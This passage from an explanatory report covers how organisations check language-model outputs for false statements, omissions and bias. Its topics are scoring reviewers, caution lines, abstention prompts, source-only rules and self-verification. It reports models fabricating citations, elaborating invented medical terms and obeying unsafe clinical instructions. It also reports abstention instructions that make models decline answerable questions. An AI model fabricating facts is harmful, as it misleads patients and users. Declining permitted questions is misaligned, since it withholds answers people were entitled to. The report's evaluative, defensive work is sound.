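# Built-in checks and after-the-fact review for bias and misinformation in language model outputs

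## The errors, the two kinds of check, and how to score them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use these models to answer customers, summarise records, sort job applications and draft reports. The output is usually fluent, but some of it is wrong. A reply may contain a false statement, or a set of replies may treat one group of people worse than another when nothing in the task justifies it.

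Organisations guard against these errors with built-in checks and post-hoc review. A built-in check is an instruction, step or required field in the prompt (the text the model receives as input) or in the template that software uses to assemble the prompt. The model that writes the text also carries out the check. In post-hoc review, a separate reader examines the finished text before or after release. That reader may be a person, another model or an ordinary program.

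### One reply from prompt to reader

In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that answers patients' questions in the days before a colonoscopy. Language models played both the patients and the assistant. In one dialogue, set 12 days before the procedure, the simulated patient asks whether they can still eat spinach salad with vinaigrette. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answers yes, and adds that the restriction on leafy greens starts five days before the procedure.

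The prompt is the earliest place for a check. Here it contained the hospital's full instruction sheet, sample dialogues that showed how to avoid common errors, and a request to reason step by step. A template could also require the model to fill in the number of days remaining and then answer, or to reread its draft against the sheet. These are all built-in checks, because the model that writes the answer also does the checking.

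Post-hoc review checks a reply after it is complete, and a different model or a person can do it. In the study, another model, DeepSeek-R1, compared each reply with the instruction sheet and labelled it correct or incorrect. The researchers then replaced every reply labelled incorrect with a message sending the patient to a health care provider. In a working service, a nurse could read the reply at the same point, and an auditor could later sample replies that patients had already received.

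A check can run before release and still be post-hoc, so timing is a poor way to tell the two kinds apart. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system in which a model writes a three-sentence account of a patient's readings. The prompt contains every number the account may use and an instruction to introduce nothing else, which is a built-in check. A separate filter then rejects any account with a number it cannot trace to the prompt, and a format test diverts malformed accounts to a fallback. Both run before the clinician sees anything, but they count as post-hoc review because software other than the model performs them. The designers also set the model's randomness low, which may reduce errors but is not a check of either kind.

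A template may also send a draft back to the model that wrote it and ask for corrections. This is still a built-in check, even if it takes several calls to the model. It matters whether the checker also wrote the text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 open models not specially trained for step-by-step reasoning, the rate of recovering the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own text. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not apply it.

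However, tests with planted errors probably overstate how well a separate reader catches mistakes. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made on their own, presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A separate reader with the same knowledge as the writer has most of the same gaps in that knowledge.

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) divides the field differently, sorting techniques by stage into detecting errors in an output, mitigating their effects, and preventing them through changes to data and training. This scheme suits a model's developer, but an organisation that buys access to a finished model usually cannot retrain it. It mainly chooses what to put in the prompt and who reads the result.

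### False statements and missing ones

Misinformation here means false or misleading content in an output, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone intended it. Hallucination is misinformation that the model invents or elaborates without support from its sources or the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the examples of a model naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and a model saying that someone has travelled to Mars.

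Their survey also separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the source or the user's instructions. An output can have one without the other. For example, a model may give the right author for *Pride and Prejudice* but add a manuscript date that is not in the source. The date may well be true, but a checker with only the source cannot confirm it.

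A model can also repeat a false claim from a user or a document. Suppose a customer writes, wrongly, that a manufacturer has recalled a kettle, and the model's reply explains how to return it. The model has invented nothing, so a rule to stay within the supplied text would not have stopped the error, and a reviewer who compares the reply only with the customer's message would approve the reply.

Anyone who scores a check therefore has to decide first what standard to judge errors by. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which studies false claims in reviews of scientific papers, counts a claim as hallucinated if the paper under review does not support it or contradicts it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated references and found that their ranking depended on how a hallucination was defined. Some tools count a reference to a real paper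 with the wrong conference as a hallucination, and others do not.

An omission is the absence of information without which an otherwise accurate answer misleads or endangers the reader. In the colonoscopy study, typical omissions were the need for a driver at check-in and the two-hour limit on drinking before the procedure. Omissions are common in medical text, where researchers have counted them most carefully:

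- Asgari and colleagues, whose results appear in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, examined 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%.
- *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward records for poisoning patients. Records by GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions and 0.24 fabrications. Physicians' own records averaged 0.68 and 0.28, so the model fabricated about as often as the doctors did and left out twice as much.
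- Ten physicians who used a summary tool inside their hospital's record system reported missing information more often than hallucinations, according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*.

An omission is harder to review than a false sentence because there is no sentence to look at. Claim-level verification, which splits a text into single factual claims and checks each against evidence, misses omissions. To find them, the reviewer needs a list of what the text should contain. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, used a reference text for this purpose and counted as an omission any safety-relevant content that the reference had and the model's version lacked.

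### Bias, and why one text seldom shows it

Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how outputs treat or portray groups of people or political positions. Research usually separates unequal decisions from demeaning portrayals. *Position is Power* (2025) calls the resulting harms allocative, where they affect who gets a resource or opportunity, and representational, where they lie in how a model describes a group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds quality of service as a separate dimension. For example, an assistant might give vaguer answers to people who write in a regional dialect. Bias can also be political, as when a model includes critics' objections in its summary of one party's tax plan but not in its summary of the rival plan.

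A reader can often recognise a slur or a crude stereotype in a single text, but unequal treatment is harder to recognise this way. If a model writes a job applicant a polite rejection letter with a plausible explanation, a reader can't tell from the letter alone whether another applicant with the same record would have received an offer. False statements do not usually pose this problem, because a reader can check a single sentence against one reliable source.

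The standard remedy is the counterfactual pair: two inputs that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, built such inputs for recruitment by matching résumés to job descriptions and then changing only the identity details, with the qualifications held constant. Two measures follow from the model's decisions:

- acceptance gap = acceptance rate for group A − acceptance rate for group B
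- flip rate = pairs in which the decision changes ÷ all pairs

The flip rate and the acceptance gap measure different things. If, in 1,000 pairs, the model accepts only the A version 60 times and only the B version 20 times, the flip rate is 8% and the acceptance gap is 4 percentage points in favour of group A. If the flips had divided 40 to 40, the flip rate would still be 8%, but the gap would be zero. That pattern suggests an erratic model, since the same résumé submitted twice may also receive two different answers. A lopsided count over many pairs is therefore much stronger evidence of bias than a single flip, which is weak evidence on its own.

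### An error is not yet a harm

An output can be wrong without harming anyone. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a review of 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics, uses terms from safety engineering to describe how harm arises. An attribute is an observable property, such as the distribution of a model's loan decisions. A hazard arises when the attribute leaves its acceptable range, and harm is what people then experience, such as losing a loan. Most of the measures in the review assess only the model or its output, and they give little indication of what range is acceptable.

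In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish what a system does in producing demeaning language from how that language affects people.

Counting errors and counting harmful errors can rank systems differently, or at least show very different gaps between them. In the colonoscopy study, medical raters classed an error as harmful if following the advice could plausibly spoil the preparation, break a medication or fasting rule, or lead to cancellation. Mistral Large made 114 errors, of which 37 were harmful. OpenAI's o3 made 17, of which 11 were harmful. o3 was safer overall, but while Mistral Large made nearly seven times as many errors, it made only about three times as many harmful ones.

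Mekky and colleagues weight their bias score by severity, giving medicine, law, recruitment and mental health a weight of three, and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of one. GPT-4.1 ranked second of eight models without the weights but fell from that place with them, mainly because it did poorly on medical and mental-health tasks. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a judgement, and another organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

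### Scoring a reviewer

A reviewer who reads finished texts one at a time can make two mistakes, passing a bad text or flagging a good one. Five measures describe the outcome:

- base rate = bad outputs before the check ÷ all outputs
- catch rate = bad outputs that the reviewer flags ÷ all bad outputs
- false-alarm rate = good outputs that the reviewer flags ÷ all good outputs
- precision = bad outputs among the flags ÷ all flags
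- residual error rate = bad outputs that remain after the check ÷ all outputs

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers and 2% of them are false. The reviewer catches 85% of the false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| True answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

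Precision is 170 ÷ 660, or about 26%. The reviewer wrongly flags only one true answer in twenty, but true answers so outnumber false ones that nearly three flags in four are mistaken. If staff correct every false answer among the flags, 30 false answers remain and the residual error rate is 0.3%. If the organisation instead withholds every flagged answer, readers also lose 490 true answers.

With b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

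precision = (c × b) ÷ (c × b + f × (1 − b))

The same reviewer's precision therefore changes with the base rate of errors. It is 81% at a base rate of 20% and about 3% at 0.2%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that a precision figure from a test set with many errors should not be applied to ordinary traffic. A second check placed after the first has the same problem, because fewer errors are left for it to find.

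A base rate near 2% is realistic for some tasks. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, the hallucination rate was 1.47%.

Kim and colleagues use 2% as a plausible share of fabricated references in submissions to a conference. The table applies their measured catch and false-alarm rates to 10,000 references, for three models without database access.

| Reviewer | Caught, of 200 | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
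|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 105 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 183 | 17 | 1,578 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 167 | 33 | 4,028 | 4% |

Gemini has the best precision of the three but misses six times as many fabrications as Claude. The better choice depends on how much harm a miss does and how many flags the staff can check. A person who reads the flags also has a catch rate, which automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny) may lower.

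The share of outputs that a reviewer flags is also a misleading estimate of how many are bad. In the 10,000-answer example the reviewer flags 6.6%, more than three times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from epidemiology to model judges, which are language models instructed to assess another model's output. In the terms used here it reads:

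estimated base rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (c − f)

With the example's figures this gives (0.066 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05), which is 0.02, the true value. The catch and false-alarm rates must come from a hand-labelled sample, which may need to be large. In one of their illustrations, it took about 200 labelled examples to narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points, which is still too wide to be much use for an error rate of 2%.

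The denominator, c − f, is known as Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for comparing model judges because it does not depend on the base rate. The example reviewer scores 0.80, and a reviewer who flags at random scores zero. However, J does not reflect workload, because it gives equal weight to a point of catch rate and a point of false alarms. At a 2% base rate, one extra point of catch rate finds two more false answers in 10,000, while one extra point of false alarms produces 98 more mistaken flags.

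A reviewer's catch and false-alarm rates can also change with the model it reviews. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two models. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09, hardly better than chance, on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Similarly, the colonoscopy filter removed 53 of the 80 faulty replies by Mistral Large (66%) but only 3 of the 15 by o3 (20%). The o3 sample is small, but a plausible explanation is that a better writing model makes subtler errors. An organisation that changes its writing model should measure its reviewer again.

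### Scoring a built-in check

A built-in check has no catch rate. An instruction to use only the attached document flags nothing. It changes the text as the model writes it, and the text that the model would have written without the instruction does not exist. The only way to score the instruction is to run the same model on the same questions with and without it and compare the error rates:

relative reduction = (error rate without − error rate with) ÷ error rate without

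If an instruction lowers the share of false answers from 2% to 1.2%, the relative reduction is 40% and the residual error rate is 1.2%. The residual error rate is the figure that can be compared with the reviewer's 0.3%.

A template that makes the model write a draft and then revise it offers slightly more to measure, because both versions exist. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts how often revision turns a wrong answer into a right one and how often it does the opposite. Both counts are needed because, when most drafts are already right, spoiling even a small share of them can cancel most of the benefit. If revision repairs 120 of the 200 false answers in the example but spoils 1% of the 9,800 true ones, it adds 98 new errors, and the total falls only from 200 to 178.

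The other drawback of a built-in check is that the model may decline questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose that an instruction to abstain (to decline or say "I don't know" when unsure) reduces false answers from 200 to 100, but the model now declines 1,500 of the 10,000 questions. It has given up 1,400 true answers to avoid 100 false ones. The error rate alone would not show this, so a fair test also records how many questions the model declined and how many it answered correctly. Deferrals by a post-hoc filter should be counted in the same way. Kaumenova and colleagues did not penalise deferrals, but they warn that unnecessary referrals to a provider would defeat the purpose of the assistant.

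Medical advice can cause harm through what it leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) scored AI advice on 100 real consultation cases and variants of them. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested.

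*IatroBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.2, one of the two models the paper had ranked as most safety-trained, had a mean harm score of 0.09 for what its answers contained and 1.13 for what they left out. Caution cannot fully explain the omissions, because Llama 4 Maverick, which was not one of those two, had the highest omission score of the six models tested.

Asking for fuller answers does not reliably help either. Wu and colleagues found that prompts encouraging completeness improved general-purpose models but worsened clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before answering.

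For unequal treatment, the test compares the gap across counterfactual pairs with and without an instruction. A useless system can score well here too, because a model that rejects every applicant has an acceptance gap of zero. The test therefore also has to report the acceptance rates and whether the model still selects qualified people.

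## Prompt instructions and templates against false statements

A language model picks each word according to probabilities that depend on all the text before it, including any instructions. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) describes a hallucination as a case where the model gives a false continuation a higher probability than a true one. An instruction can sometimes make the true continuation more likely than the false one, but it adds no knowledge unless it comes with a document. If a model never learned the date of a minor treaty, no wording will produce the right date. An instruction can at most make "I don't know" more likely than a guess.

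The simplest built-in checks are a sentence or two long, and the most elaborate make the model question and rewrite its own draft.

### Caution lines

A caution line warns the model that something in the input may be wrong. A hospital might write:

> Some details in this case may be inaccurate. If you do not recognise a test, sign or diagnosis, say so and do not explain it.

Without a warning, models tend to accept the terms a user gives them, probably because in their training text a question about a disease is usually followed by a description of that disease. The warning makes them more likely to question the term.

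Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested a mitigation prompt using 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had validated. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025) gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The cases came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six models produced 5,400 answers under default settings, with the mitigation prompt, and at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words.

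An answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. One model, for example, described the non-existent Casper-Lew syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and separately tested how patients' demographic labels changed its decisions.

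| Model | Elaborated, without the prompt | Elaborated, with the prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 (follow-up) | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the caution line and much better with it. This is likely because GPT-5 follows instructions more closely, including the implied instruction to explain whatever the user mentions. A model's default behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how well a caution line will work on it.

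Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement. One would expect this if the false elaboration was already the most probable continuation, because less randomness only makes the model choose the most probable words more consistently. Short cases led to slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

Descriptions of the mitigation prompt differ. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, describes it in the press release *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* as a one-line caution that the information provided might be inaccurate. HealthDay quotes a broader description from the researchers, in which the prompt has the model "use only clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating further". If the broader description is right, the prompt also restricted the model's sources and allowed it to abstain, and the experiment can't separate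 the effects of these parts. An organisation that copies only the warning may see a smaller reduction.

The scoring also allowed an answer to pass if it ignored the invented detail, according to Medical Economics (2025). Such an answer contains no false statement, but it gives no warning to a doctor who has typed the wrong name for a test.

The experiment measures resistance to a false premise. The researchers knew in advance which detail was false, so they could mark each answer without settling a medical question. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) uses the same method in orthodontics, with 45 of its 100 questions naming something that does not exist.

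The results provide little evidence about errors that the model introduces itself. A model may give the wrong dose of a real drug or invent a clinical trial in reply to an accurate question. A warning that the user's information might be wrong does not address those errors, and the planted-detail test would not detect them.

Every case in the test contained an invented detail, so the results also don't show how often the prompt makes a model reject a real but rare term. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 real queries contain a false term, and that the prompt lowers elaboration from 53% to 23%, as it did for GPT-4o. It then prevents 15 false answers. If it also makes the model wrongly object to 2% of the sound queries, it adds 199 needless objections. Organisations testing such a prompt should therefore include cases with unusual but genuine terms.

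*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026), a larger study, tested short reminders against a different problem, obedience to unsafe instructions. The rate of potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% when a reminder encouraged the model to verify or escalate requests that conflicted with safety. Nineteen of the 20 open-weight models improved.

The average combines two types of case with very different results. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that with the reminder, harmful choices fell from 10.6% to 7.2% in synthetic cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% in cases based on real hospital discharges. There were about five times as many synthetic cases, and weighting the two sets accordingly reproduces the overall rates.

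Repeated runs also sometimes gave different results. In 80.4% of the groups of ten matched runs, all ten answers fell into the same category, but some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices. A caution line that works in one run may fail in another on the same input.

### Permission to abstain

The next device gives the model an acceptable alternative to guessing:

> If you are not sure of the answer, reply "I don't know". No answer is better than a wrong one.

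Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three older OpenAI models with an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The instruction was in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions. Ten of the 50 questions came with enough context to answer them, and the right response to the other 40 was to decline. Of those 40, some had no useful context, some had two contradictory sources, some had a passage on the right topic that lacked the answer, and others added a demand for a confident reply.

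| Model | Hallucinated, without the instruction | Hallucinated, with it | Declined, without it | Declined, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 42% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 30% | 76% |

However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions. With only one refusal per model, this 10% rate is very uncertain, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

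Even so, the instruction could prevent many correct answers in practice, because most real questions have an answer. Suppose that only 500 of 10,000 questions are unanswerable and GPT-4o-mini behaves as it did in the test. Without the instruction, it would give about 238 false answers. The instruction would prevent them all, but the model would also decline 950 questions that it could have answered correctly. If it wrongly declined only 1% of answerable questions, that number would fall to 95. An organisation needs a good estimate of this rate to decide whether the instruction is worthwhile.

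Hintsanen also gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with no context. No model declined any question without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, while GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. The scoring treated every answer as a hallucination, including any that were true, so these figures measure how often the models followed the instruction. Declining every question without a source may suit a legal database, but a general assistant that did so would be of little use.

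In both of these tests the model could see that the prompt lacked the evidence. It is harder for a model to judge whether its own memory is reliable, and this is what matters when a user asks a factual question without supplying a document. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics, measures how often models guess in this situation:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

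Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was then the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

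If two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives 236 wrong answers and declines 164 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% gives 16 wrong answers and declines 384. About 28% of the answers a user gets from the first model would be wrong, compared with less than 3% from the second.

A model can have a high rate and still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it also guesses often. This combination may make its errors harder for users to notice.

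A low hallucination rate can also reflect too much caution, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining scores zero, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of:

p − k × (1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer is three times as costly, the threshold is 75%, and if it is nine times as costly, 90%. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proposed stating such a threshold in the questions used to test models. A template can do the same:

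> Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero.

This works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

Anh-Hoang and colleagues compared how much prompts and models affect hallucination rates. They measured prompt sensitivity by taking one model's hallucination rate under each of several prompt styles and averaging the distance of these rates from their mean. Model variability is the same calculation for one prompt across several models. The median prompt sensitivity was 7.9 percentage points and the median model variability was 5.7, so wording mattered about as much as the choice of model. But they tested older models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and guessing rates vary much more among late-2026 models, probably mostly because of training. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)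 attributes that Google model's gains partly to less hallucination.

An instruction can make a model decline more often, but it is less clear that it can help the model decline the questions it would get wrong. Suppose an instruction makes the imaginary model with 600 right and 236 wrong answers decline 100 of those questions at random. It loses about 72 right answers and avoids about 28 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate falls from 59% to 44%, but 28% of the answers it still gives are wrong, the same share as before. If it could identify its own errors perfectly, the same 100 refusals would remove 100 wrong answers. Real models fall between these two cases, and the share of given answers that are wrong shows where.

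### Instructions to use only supplied sources

A source-only instruction changes the task from recalling facts to reading a document:

> Answer only from the document below. If it does not contain the answer, or if it contradicts itself, say so. Do not add facts from elsewhere.

The second sentence matters because a model given a document may still answer questions that the document does not. In Hintsanen's test, GPT-4o-mini without the abstention instruction answered 30% of the questions whose context was on topic but lacked the answer. When two sources disagreed, it answered every time. The abstention instruction reduced both rates to zero, but each rate is based on only ten questions.

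Prompts that direct a model to the relevant guideline can also help. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* tested GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 on how to manage abnormal cervical screening results. A package of such prompts was associated with better performance in all three models. The weaker models gained more in absolute terms, though the difference in gains was not statistically significant.

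Instructing a model to use only the supplied source does not protect against false claims in the source itself. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a test of nine models with more than a million prompts, in which the models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) explains that the researchers made the hospital notes by inserting one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries. One recommendation told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. A model that faithfully summarised this note would repeat the bad advice. The instruction could even make this more likely, since it discourages the model from using medical knowledge that contradicts the note.

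This conflicts with the caution line, which encourages the model to treat its input as possibly wrong. A template with both instructions should specify which part of the input each covers. For instance, it could tell the model to treat the hospital's guideline as authoritative and the patient's message as unconfirmed.

A model can also misread a reliable source. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* acknowledges that the number filter in its hospital system limits fabrication but not misinterpretation. A summary that correctly copied an oxygen saturation of 86% but called it normal would pass the filter and leave the patient at risk.

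### Required fields for source, date and confidence

A template can require the model to complete certain fields for each claim:

> Source (title and page, or "none"):
> Date of the source (or "unknown"):
> Claim:
> Confidence (high, medium or low):

The order of the fields in a template matters because the model fills them in from top to bottom. When the source comes first, the claim that follows depends partly on it. If the claim comes first, the model tends to produce a source that fits what it has already written. The template also needs to allow the model to leave any field empty. Otherwise the model has to write something, and the most likely text may be a plausible invention.

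Models invent sources often enough to cause serious concern. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain and nerve injuries. More than half of the references contained an inaccuracy. GPT fabricated 27% of its references entirely, and Grok fabricated 50%. Many of the fabricated references had plausible authors, a recognisable journal and coherent volume and page numbers, so a reader could not distinguish them from real ones without searching a database.

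A completed source field is no evidence that the claim is true, but it gives a reviewer something specific to look up. The field is more reliable when the source is already in the prompt. The template can then ask for the exact sentence that supports the claim, and a program can check whether that sentence appears in the source, though a reader must still judge whether it supports the claim.

The date field is meant to reveal outdated information. A model may give last year's tax threshold because its training ended before the change, and a date would alert the reader. But if the model is relying on its training data, the date comes from there too and may be wrong. It's safer to have software insert today's date and the date of each supplied document into the template.

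The confidence field is the weakest of these, since the model produces the word "high" by the same process as the claim. Even a measured form of confidence can mislead, because a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. Hintsanen tried a separate program that blocked an answer if the model's replies varied when the question was repeated or reworded, or if they had little overlap with the context. When two sources disagreed, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to choose one side and repeat it, and the program let through answers to 70% of these questions. A model's description of its own confidence deserves no more trust than such a measure until someone has compared it with a sample of hand-checked answers.

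Adding fields also makes the prompt longer, which may harm small models. In *POaaS*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three automatic prompt-improvement methods, which often produce long, highly structured instructions. They used two Llama models with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own device. GPT-5 judged whether the answers contained hallucinations.

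| Method | Free of hallucination, 3B model | Free of hallucination, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 44.5% | 51.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.6% | 50.9% |
| OPRO | 42.7% | 49.8% |
| PromptWizard | 41.3% | 48.1% |
| Minimal edits (POaaS) | 48.1% | 53.3% |

The damage to reasoning was much greater. On one set of difficult reasoning tasks, PromptWizard lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 42.2% to 10.4%.

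These results do not prove that length was the cause. The small models had to write the improved prompts as well as answer them, although the three methods were designed to use much larger models for the writing. The minimal-edit method, which the researchers developed themselves, can also add up to three relevant facts to a prompt, so its advantage may come partly from the extra information. Still, an organisation that uses a small model should test each new field and remove any that do not help.

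### Draft, question, answer and revise

The most elaborate of these devices makes the model examine its own draft in stages. The best-known version is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question separately.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of those answers.

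Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. In the second step the model asks where Hillary Clinton was born. In the third it answers Chicago, and in the fourth it removes the name. A template for the last three steps might read:

> List each factual claim in the draft and write one question that would test it. Answer each question without using the draft. Then rewrite the draft and remove any claim that your answers contradict.

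The instruction to answer "without using the draft" is hard to enforce in a single prompt, because the draft is still in the text the model works from. It is more reliable to send each question in a separate call that leaves out the draft. If a separate verifier answers the questions instead, the procedure becomes post-hoc review.

The 2023 experiments used Llama 65B, a weak model by current standards. On questions that asked for a list, the procedure reduced the average number of wrong items per answer by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68, but also reduced the number of right items by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38. The share of listed items that were correct rose from 17% to 36%.

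The method worked because Llama was more accurate when answering a narrow question, such as "Where was this person born?", than when producing a whole list from memory. It answered about 70% of the short verification questions correctly, although only 17% of the items in its original lists were right. Splitting up the task therefore helps when the model has learned a fact but failed to use it. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace, it will probably give the same wrong answer in the third step, and the error will remain.

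### Why models miss their own errors

Many templates skip these steps and end with a general request:

> Review your answer, find any mistakes and correct them.

Early reports of success in prompting models to correct their own answers were misleading. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) showed that some experiments had used the correct answers, which a real user would not have, to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore revised only wrong answers. Without this help, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no clear evidence that prompting alone produced successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Models did better with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running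 code.

Several things could explain this. A model that lacks a fact when it writes a draft still lacks it when it reviews the draft. The model also predicts its review from text that includes the draft, which makes it more likely to agree with the draft. And a request to find mistakes implies that there are some, so the model may change an answer that was right. GPT-4 had made so few errors on the mathematics problems that its review spoiled more answers than it corrected.

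Outside evidence, such as web pages, can be wrong, but it helps because its errors are less likely to match the model's own. The hospital system's designers cite another medical system, MedROAD V2, in which a required web search to verify the generated content reduced the hallucination rate from roughly 10% to roughly 3%, a relative reduction of about 70%. Each answer took three to five times as long.

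For mathematics and programming, asking a reasoning model to check its work may add little, because the model often does so already. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. During training, the models attempt many problems with checkable answers and are rewarded for correct ones, which gives them practice in going back over faulty steps. In work on planted errors, Tsui attributes the blind spot in other models partly to training examples that rarely show a writer making and then correcting a mistake.

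Working through a calculation again can expose a mistake because the steps must agree with each other. Factual errors are harder to catch this way because a false date or an invented reference may not contradict anything else in the answer. Rereading the answer cannot show that a cited journal article does not exist.

The cervical screening study included a small test of self-checking in recent models. After answering 36 scenarios, each model reviewed its responses against a checklist. Gemini 3 Flash corrected unsafe major errors in three responses and DeepSeek V3.2 in six. GPT-5.3 had no such errors to correct under the guideline-directed prompt. No safe response became unsafe after review, a better outcome than GPT-4's in 2023.

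However, nine corrections are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not report significance tests. Although none of the roughly 100 responses contained a spoiled answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which could matter for a model that already makes few errors. The checklist may explain part of the improvement because, unlike a general request to find mistakes, it told the models what to look for.

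Longer reasoning does not reliably stop a model from guessing either. GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate was 59% at its maximum effort setting, which gives it the most opportunity to reconsider an answer.

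## Prompt instructions against bias

An instruction against bias tells a model to disregard something in the input, such as an applicant's name, whereas a caution line tells it to question something there. The instruction may weaken the name's influence, but the name is still part of the text from which the model predicts its answer.

Organisations use several forms:

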